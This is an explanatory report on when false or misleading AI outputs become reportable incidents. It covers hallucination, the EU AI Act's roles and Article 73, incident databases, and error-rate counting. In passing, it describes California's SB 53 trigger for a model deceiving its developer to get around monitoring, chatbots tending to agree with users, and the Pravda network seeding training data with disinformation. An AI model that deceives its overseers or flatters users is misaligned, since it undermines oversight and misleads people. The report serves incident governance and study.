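# When a misleading AI output counts as a reportable incident for an organization

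## What has to be decided when an AI system says something false

AI incident reporting means telling someone, inside or outside an organization, that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had incident reporting systems for decades, but the rules for AI are new and vary from place to place. They are hard to apply to false statements, which chatbots and search summaries produce constantly. Most of these statements do no damage, and hardly anyone reports them. An organization that discovers one has to make several separate judgements to decide whether anyone needs to be told.

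For example, a clothes shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks the chatbot on its website how long she has to return an £80 coat, and it answers 60 days. She posts the coat on day 45, and the shop refuses the refund.

One decision is whether the output was misleading. Here it plainly was, because the number is wrong. But an output can also mislead without saying anything false. If the chatbot had correctly said 30 days but left out that the shop never takes back sale items, a reasonable customer could still have believed something untrue. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, covers what an AI agent leaves out as well as what it tells customers.

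The organization has to decide whether the false answer caused harm. The customer is £80 worse off, but the answer caused that loss only if she would otherwise have met the real deadline. If she had been abroad until day 44, for example, she would have missed it anyway. If she had seen the correct date on the returns page in time, this would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

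The organization has to decide whether the harm was serious enough to report. Eighty pounds may matter a good deal to her but not to a regulator. Laws set very different thresholds for when a duty begins. Some thresholds are based on deaths or money lost, while others depend on materiality, which is roughly whether the falsehood would have changed a reasonable person's decision.

Attribution means deciding which party the output belongs to. The shop displayed the answer, a software vendor may have built the chatbot, another company probably trained the underlying model, and the customer chose to rely on what she read.

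Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Many false outputs harm nobody, and even when the harm is obvious, the parties can argue for years about whose output it was.

### Where the false answer came from

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It builds an answer piece by piece from those probabilities. It does not look up the shop's returns policy unless someone has connected the policy to it, and a sentence with the wrong number reads as smoothly as one with the right number. A confident, plausible falsehood of this sort is usually called a hallucination.

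Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, related these errors to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that cannot do the sorting will also generate invalid statements. For a model fresh from its first round of training, on text that contains no errors at all, they proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

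The misclassification rate is how often the model mislabels statements when it is used to sort an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both corrections are small for a fact like a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Flawed training text can push the rate higher. A small shop's returns deadline is a similar kind of fact because it is arbitrary, few pages mention it, and a model can't infer it from a pattern.

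Later rounds of training ought to teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their preferences rewards fabrication.

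Researchers disagree about how fully hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The two positions seem to differ mainly over whether declining to answer counts as a failure. Either way, a business that runs a chatbot should expect some false outputs, so a false output alone is a poor trigger for a report.

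The error may also come from the source data rather than from guessing. Perhaps the shop left last winter's 60-day Christmas offer on its website and the chatbot repeated it accurately. Bad source data can also be planted deliberately. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence that seeded AI training data with disinformation. In an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time.

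Someone may also have set the system up badly. The Competition and Markets Authority describes a case similar to the coat example, in which an agent does not always take account of a shop's extended returns policy. The authority advises the business to correct the prompts and workflows quickly.

Finally, the customer may have asked a leading question, such as "I've got 60 days, haven't I?", and the system may have answered yes. Even then, the system's training contributes to the error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their judgements favours agreement.

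### Who the parties are, and why the cause matters

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, names the main parties. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The user is the person who reads or acts on the output, and the affected person is whoever bears the consequences.

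In the coat case, the company that trained the model and the vendor that built the chatbot on top of it are both providers, and the shop is the deployer. The customer is both the user and the affected person. At a bank, these would be different people. The user would be the loan officer who reads an AI-generated credit score, and the affected person would be the applicant, who loses the loan and may never see the score.

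One company can hold two roles. A shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand is both provider and deployer, and a laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. Roles can also change after a sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system (one used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring) if it puts its name on or substantially modifies one already on the market, or if it changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

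The cause of an error matters because it indicates who could have prevented it. If the model invented a deadline, that includes both its developer and whoever let it answer without access to the policy. If the error came from an outdated web page, the shop could have prevented it. The AI Act applies similar reasoning to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls that data.

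It is harder to decide whether harm is reportable when a user's mistake contributed to it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), harm counts towards a report if it arises from the system's intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, but not from users' "unexpected errors". Customers often ask leading questions, so a wrong answer to one is hard to attribute to an unexpected error. The case for counting the harm is weaker when a customer gives the chatbot fake instructions to make it promise a refund. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, makes a similar distinction in its coding rules. It classifies an incident under the system's capability if a wrong output harmed the person it concerned, and under human interaction if someone used a working system against another person.

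The cause of the error may not change the shop's responsibility to the customer, though. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Whether the error came from the model itself or from the vendor's misconfiguration then matters mostly to the shop's dispute with its supplier.

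A general notice that AI can make mistakes does not obviously help the shop either. In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, the philosopher Boyd (2026) compares such a notice to the remark "I'm only human" from a friend who has confidently given wrong directions. The friend has not withdrawn the directions by saying this, and he still owes an apology.

Causes also take time to establish. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that organizations using the European Commission's reporting template give only the likely cause early on and the definitive cause in a final report. An organization cannot delay reporting until it has settled whose fault the error was.

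### Five possible responses

A business that finds a false output can record the error in an internal log, notify its supplier, notify an authority, tell the people affected, or disclose the error publicly. Each response reaches a wider audience than the one before it, and a serious case may call for several at once.

The log comes first because everything else depends on it. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep, for at least six months, any automatically generated logs they control. But automatic records miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the coat case, the record would probably begin with a complaint.

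That complaint would most likely go to the shop. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time, and a government agency 10% of the time. If shops do not pass complaints on, the vendor may never learn that its chatbot misstates deadlines.

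Article 26 requires that step for high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that "immediately" means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance. These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). They would not apply to the shop even then, because answering questions about refunds is not a high-risk use.

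Telling affected people serves a different purpose from telling an authority. The customer needs to know that she can ask for her money back, and others who received the same answer need the right date before day 30. Public disclosure reaches people the shop cannot identify. It is also how researchers usually learn of cases, though few cases reach them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it before a public database can pick it up. If a customer assumes that she misread the deadline, her case stops at the second step.

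### Reporting and liability

Reportability is a legal duty to notify an authority, while liability is a duty to compensate someone or to stop doing something. Either can arise without the other, though people often confuse them.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts how the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. The airline was liable for the false promise but had no mandatory AI incident report to file, because Canada had only proposed requiring such reports.

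California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, is an example of the opposite case. One of its reporting triggers is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues point out that this trigger requires no confirmed harm. If a model met that test by giving its developer a false account of its actions, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had suffered a loss to claim for.

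There are practical reasons to separate learning from incidents from holding companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom do both well, because people who fear a fine don't report. The American system for confidential aviation reports avoids this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect them. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports.

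### How much to report

A reporting threshold can be too low or too high. If it is too low, trivial errors overwhelm the authority. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which Google's AI search summaries contained mistakes about 10% of the time, and calculate that this comes to 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. That total is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of that rate would be nearly 14 million a day. Reviewing reports is expensive even at ordinary volumes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that ten years of mandatory cyber-incident reports to one US agency would cost billions of dollars. The European Commission justifies its focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action.

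A high reporting threshold misses patterns of small harms. If the chatbot gives 5,000 customers the wrong deadline and each loses £80, the total loss is £400,000, but no single case would be large enough to concern a regulator. Harmless errors are also informative. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had hurt nobody.

Vague or badly drawn reporting thresholds cause problems because companies learn what they can leave unreported. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

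Counting related errors together is one way to ease the trade-off. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI. They applied draft criteria to ten incidents and found that grouping revealed harms that had looked minor individually. Because they tested only ten incidents and judged them against their own criteria, their results show that assessing errors one at a time can miss such harms, but not how often it does.

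For errors that never stop, they suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate. A chatbot that misstates one deadline in a thousand would prompt no report until that rate jumped. Either method needs someone who can see that the cases are related. A shop may receive three complaints about refund dates and think little of them, but the vendor, whose chatbot is on hundreds of websites, could recognise a common fault if the shops passed their complaints on.

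## How incident databases define, classify and count false outputs

Public incident databases collect AI failures from across the industry, mostly from news reports. They can show whether different companies' chatbots make the same mistake, which a vendor cannot learn from complaints about its own chatbot. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated news monitor. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports and on human editors to check them. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers automated systems that people would not always call AI. No company has a legal duty to report to any of them. The three databases use different criteria to decide which false outputs to record.

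### Three definitions of an incident

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's vocabulary after a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm must be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

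The OECD's definition of an AI incident does not mention false statements, but its notes list misinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights. They list financial loss and damage to an organization's reputation under property. The definition sets no minimum loss, so the customer who lost £80 because a chatbot misstated the shop's returns deadline has suffered an AI incident in the OECD's sense.

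A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of the listed harms. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means, and they accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. The OECD therefore separates actual harm from potential harm, and it reuses its definition of an incident in its common reporting framework.

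The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough if at least one source supports the essential facts. The editors do not decide who is right, and they signal doubt with words such as "reportedly". To judge whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

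Their guide counts an event as near harm only if the system started a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system stopped it. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, that is near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its own safeguard worked. If there is a danger but no actual event, the database stores it separately as an "issue".

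AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has caused or could cause harm. The other two definitions don't require the event to become public, although in practice their databases can only find out about it if it does.

The coat example shows how the same wrong answer moves between categories. The table applies each definition to three versions of it.

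| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer trusts the 60-day answer and loses £80 | Incident | Probably an incident, if a public source describes it | Incident, if it becomes public |
| She trusts it, but a shop assistant happens to warn her in time | Hazard | Near harm, and so an incident | Possibly an incident, as potential harm |
| Nobody relies on the answer | Hazard, if it could plausibly have cost someone money | Usually an issue or an ordinary product error | Probably nothing, unless it causes a public row |

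The bottom row matters most for false outputs because most of them fall there. Atherton and McGregor presume that hallucinations do not qualify if they stay inside testing or private drafting. An invented legal citation is normally a product error if a colleague catches it in the draft, but it becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court. The OECD's hazard category is less helpful. Taken literally, it would cover nearly every chatbot hallucination, since almost any wrong answer could plausibly mislead somebody.

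A falsehood can still do harm even if nobody acts on it. A chatbot that falsely tells people a named man is a convicted thief, for example, may ruin his reputation. Reliance is therefore a useful test for advice, such as a refund date, but a poor one for accusations. Besides reliance, Atherton and McGregor's editors look for psychological injury, the disclosure of private information and burdens on official procedures, and even a short-lived injury to reputation may qualify.

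### One court filing under four schemes

The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying the cases it accepts, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. The schemes can differ widely, as they do for an incident in which the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*. Atherton and McGregor treat the parties to the case as the people harmed.

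The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harm mainly by whether it is tangible. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, tangible harm is material and generally observable, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm, such as an invasion of privacy or a violation of rights, can't be observed directly, even when its causes and consequences can. CSET considers data on tangible harm more consistent and easier to analyse. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur.

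The AI Incident Database lists four elements that a case must have to count as AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The court filing probably has all four. If the other side paid its lawyers to check the false material, the case involves a tangible financial loss. If the record shows only that the court received a defective document, the harm is intangible, because it affects the fairness or efficiency of the proceedings. Two coders could reasonably classify the case differently if only one of them had seen the lawyers' bills.

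The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, offers two classification schemes. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. For the bankruptcy motion, "unintentional" and "after deployment" clearly apply. The cause is harder to classify because the AI system generated the errors and a human filed them without catching them. The coder's choice between "AI" and "human" directs attention to either the tool or the firm.

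MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The filing could go under false or misleading information, because the motion contained it. It also fits overreliance on AI, because lawyers trusted a draft they should have checked, and the subdomain for systems that lack the capability needed for the task. All three labels are accurate, but if a database permits only one per case, people who search for either of the others won't find the filing.

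Goals, Methods and Failures records what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical failure caused the incident, and coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". The goal of this system, drafting legal text, is known, and the method was presumably a language model. Unless the firm or its supplier explains what went wrong, coders can only mark the technical failure as "potential", because the tool may have invented the material or retrieved something real and garbled it.

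This last scheme would give the motion the same codes even if a partner had caught the errors an hour before filing. CSET's scheme would record no actual harm for the caught draft. The two events are equally informative to a developer trying to fix the tool, but a regulator may care only about the filed version. That is a good reason to keep both kinds of scheme. Sidhu and colleagues likewise think several taxonomies can usefully coexist, although they see conflicting definitions as a source of friction because definitions determine legal duties.

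AIAAIC has built its own taxonomy for the general public. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine top-level categories of harm and 69 subcategories. Volunteers separately annotated entries from the repository, compared their answers and revised the definitions where their answers differed. This process can reduce disagreement about wording, but it cannot supply missing facts, such as whether the opposing lawyers charged for the extra work.

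### One error, 10,000 customers

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 customers the wrong deadline for returns. Of these, 2,000 send their goods back late, and the shop refuses refunds to 1,500 of them. The number of incidents could be one, 10,000 or 1,500, depending on whether a database counts faults, false outputs or losses.

The OECD's definition allows "a series of events" to be a single incident, so a count of one is permissible. Editors of the AI Incident Database would probably also count one incident if a newspaper reported the story as one episode at one shop. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every post, transaction or target in a campaign. Editors do create one when a smaller event has, for example, its own date, victim and consequences that sources document independently.

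If the same chatbot then misled customers of a second shop, the editors might record a "variant", meaning a distinct incident involving the same system and substantially similar causes and harm. To do so, they need to know that both shops used the same system. Shops rarely say whose chatbot they use, so the editors may only be able to link the two records as related. A single fault at a vendor could then appear in the database as several separate incidents.

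Automated counting can instead record one event several times. The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window. If one newspaper covers the refunds on Monday and another follows up the next week, the monitor may record two incidents. A false output that affected one customer could therefore produce more entries than one that affected 10,000 customers but was covered in a single article.

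Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem, and it may not have a single solution. An engineer repairing the chatbot needs to know that there is one fault. A consumer regulator needs the number of losses (1,500), and a researcher measuring reliability needs the number of false outputs (10,000) and the number of correct ones. A record that gives the number of faults, losses and false outputs can serve all of these people, but one that gives only "one incident" omits the losses and the number of false outputs.

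### What the totals contain

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Atherton (2026) reports that editors added 148 records between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. He warns against treating these as three months of events, because some records came from a backlog of older reporting and one cluster came from a concentrated collection of stories from Kosovo.

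The OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards around September 2026, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total, although the two probably draw on many of the same news stories. Earlier that year, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries described no actual harm.

One of the September entries covers a warning by China's minister of state security that foreign actors were using AI for espionage and disinformation. According to the monitor's summary, no direct harm had yet occurred. Atherton and McGregor would presumably leave this story out of their incident collection, since they exclude general concerns not tied to a specific event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns of errors and omissions.

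These totals combine false outputs with car crashes, deepfakes, wrongful arrests and other incidents. Counting only the false outputs would require classifying every record consistently, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole AI Incident Database. CSET classified nearly 300 of the database's incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closer. It sorts incidents by MIT's domains, distinguishes ten types of harm based on CSET's work and scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). But counting the incidents in its misinformation domain would miss any false output that a coder had classified under overreliance or system failure, as could easily happen with the bankruptcy motion.

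The records show that certain false outputs keep recurring. Invented legal citations have become common enough that Atherton and McGregor give them their own section, as they do deepfakes and automated driving. Calculating the share of AI-assisted legal work that contains invented citations would also require knowing the total amount of such work.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Researchers can estimate error rates directly by asking several chatbots a fixed set of questions and checking the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 45% includes poor sourcing, such as crediting a claim to an article that did not contain it. The answers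 date from mid-2025, several generations of models ago, so the rates may well be lower now.

The two percentages measure different things. A wrong date misleads anyone who believes it, while a missing source may still leave the reader with a true belief. The results also depend on which questions are asked. For example, NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network's propaganda deliberately asked about the network's narratives. People's everyday questions are often easier, and nobody outside the companies has a representative sample of them.

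Even a much lower rate produces enormous numbers. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. Suppose that each of them asked one factual question a week and that only 1% of the answers were wrong. The result would be

850,000,000 × 0.01 = 8.5 million wrong answers a week

Most of ChatGPT's wrong answers would do no damage. If one in 10,000 harmed somebody's finances, health or reputation, there would be 850 harmful answers a week, or about 11,000 in three months. The AI Incident Database added 148 records of all kinds in the three months to July 2026. Even if every record had concerned a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they would have covered little more than 1% of the harmful cases.

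That result depends heavily on an invented figure for the share of wrong answers that do harm. If the share were only one in a million, there would be about 110 harmful cases in three months, and the database's intake would look almost adequate. Error-rate studies cannot provide the real figure because they check answers without following the people who read them. To estimate how many reportable events a chatbot causes, an organization would also need to know how often people act on its wrong answers and what happens to them when they do.

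### Why a rising count can mislead

Even a perfectly classified database would be hard to read over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that a raw count mixes together. One is exposure, meaning how many opportunities for harm there were. Another is how often each opportunity led to harm. The third is how likely anyone was to notice the harm and report it. In simplified form,

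recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded

If the number of recorded incidents doubles, chatbots may have become less reliable, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested in their errors.

The researchers tested their method on conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States. For 2024 and 2025 separately, they asked how many of these conversations included a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Such responses need not contain a falsehood, but counting them poses the same problem as counting false outputs.

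The researchers first estimated exposure, using OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to all American chatbot users, whose number they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

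They then used OpenAI's published evaluations to estimate that about 60% of the chatbot's responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. From these rates, they estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm rose by about two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classify this pattern as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous.

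The public databases gave a very different impression:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated share of relevant conversations that went badly | 60% | 33% |

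A search of the OECD monitor would have shown a nearly tenfold rise, but most of it disappeared when the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Of the AI Incident Database's 12 records for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts covering many people. The researchers estimated, using a language model, that the records contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total, nearly all from two of the composite accounts. The total therefore changes by several orders of magnitude depending on whether a composite account counts as one incident or as every harm it covers.

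The estimate of 4 million is also uncertain. OpenAI ran its evaluations on conversations it described as challenging, so the 60% figure probably overstates how often ChatGPT responded badly in ordinary ones. The trend is still valid only if the overstatement stayed about the same from year to year. The researchers also assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. That is doubtful for character-based companions, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

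When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the "mitigating" label received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", in which each exposure becomes more dangerous, 9.8%. The data favour the view that chatbots became safer per conversation but do not establish it. They give much stronger reason to distrust the tenfold rise.

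The same calculation would be possible for wrong refund dates or voting instructions if companies published how many questions their chatbots receive on those topics. Without such a figure, the method often cannot produce a classification. The researchers tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either.

### What news-based records can establish

A news-based record is good evidence that a particular failure can happen. It often includes the names of the system, the business that used it and the people affected, and it may include court documents or an official finding. An organization that has just found an error can use these records to learn whether others have made the same one and what the consequences were. The records can also give a rough lower bound on harm, once someone has removed the duplicates and composite stories.

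Incident databases are much weaker evidence of how common a failure is. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral is far more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even if the model harms far more people. Companies add little to the record. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that, without laws or reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge incidents that could expose them to legal or financial trouble.

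The records also depend on a relatively small group of people. By the time of the monitoring study, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, or 84%. Most of these contributors submitted articles they happened to read, so the database's apparent trends could change if a few of them changed their reading habits.

Comparisons between companies are especially risky. A company with a billion users will have more recorded incidents than a small rival with a worse product, and Atherton and McGregor advise against treating incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They also say a lack of records does not show that a sector or country has had no incidents. If a shop finds no records for its chatbot vendor in the database, it has learned very little about whether the chatbot gives customers the right date.

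## The EU rule for high-risk systems: when a false output is a serious incident

A public database records a false output only if somebody notices it and somebody else writes about it. *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that builds it, to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. This authority is the national regulator that checks products already on sale. The duty covers a false output only if a high-risk system produced it and it led to one of the harms on the Act's list.

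The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft is still the fullest account of how the Commission would apply the rule, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

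### Which systems the rule covers

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and ambulance dispatch. Customer service is not on the list, so a shop's chatbot normally falls outside the rule, however serious the harm it causes. If the chatbot told a customer to clean her coat with a dangerous mixture of household chemicals and she spent a week in hospital, nobody would have to report it under Article 73.

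The same technology can come within the rule if a business changes its purpose. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duty to report. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the original developer to share documentation and known failure modes with such a business. The developer does not have to do this if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the employer may have to investigate alone.

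The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only helps users with matters unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. For example, an assistant in a gas boiler's app is outside the definition if it only explains how to change the display language, but might be inside it if it tells owners how to relight the boiler, because a wrong answer could cause an explosion.

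### Incidents and malfunctions

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident" by itself, but the European Commission's draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples of both include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour.

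Most false outputs of high-risk systems are misclassifications, such as a hiring tool labeling a qualified applicant unsuitable or a dispatch system labeling an urgent call routine. A misclassification that leads to serious harm can probably count as a serious incident even if it falls within the provider's stated error rate. If a provider states that its tool misjudges 3% of applicants, one misjudged applicant does not show that the tool has fallen short of its documentation. But the Commission lists misclassifications without requiring an unusual number of them, and it does not want anyone to draw a strict line between incidents and malfunctions.

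### Harm that passes through a human decision

High-risk systems often advise a person who then makes the decision. Under the Commission's test, a failure is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it, and the cause can be indirect. Coders who use the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy have to choose whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, but the Commission's test does not require that choice.

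The European Commission gives four examples of indirect causes, and in each a person makes the final decision using a false output from an AI system. One system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a physician who relies on it makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. Another classifies a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. A credit-scoring system wrongly flags somebody as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan. A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those it passed.

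Under this test, the false label in the second medical example led to the harm, because the doctor would have found the condition without the AI system. If no doctor could have found the condition that day, the label would still have been wrong, but the harm would probably have happened anyway.

The draft excludes users' unexpected errors from reporting, but not reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a hiring tool's instructions tell recruiters to read every CV, but busy recruiters read only those with the highest scores. If the tool wrongly gave every applicant over 50 a low score, the harm would be partly due to the recruiters' neglect. The provider could hardly call that neglect unexpected, because Article 14 of the Act already requires that human overseers be able to guard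 against the tendency to over-rely on automated output.

If a recruiter instead attached the wrong person's CV to an application, the false score would result from user error, and under the draft the provider would probably have nothing to report. That could change if the tool's design made such mix-ups easy, since the provider could then have foreseen them.

### How serious the harm must be

**Health.** The first kind of harm is death or serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission's definition of serious harm includes a hospital stay, a longer stay for a patient already there, temporary impairment of a body function, treatment needed to prevent such an impairment, and psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. A false output could qualify if it leads to even one patient returning for unplanned surgery.

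A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. Most of the Commission's examples of irreversible disruption are physical, such as contaminated water or a destroyed power substation. But one is the corruption of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore. False outputs could cause this directly, for example if an AI system wrote wrong entries into a register for months and no clean copy survived.

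**Property and the environment.** The Commission considers damage to property serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose. The cost or loss of value should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, so €1 million of damage to a €30 million building would fall below the minimum even though a €20 repair to a €300 toy would exceed it. The Commission would take into account cultural value, permanence and the effect on people's livelihoods as well. Its examples of serious environmental harm include contamination and the disruption of ecosystems.

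These property measures are based on physical damage. A false credit score can cost somebody thousands of euros without damaging any object, and the draft does not explain whether lost money alone counts as harm to property.

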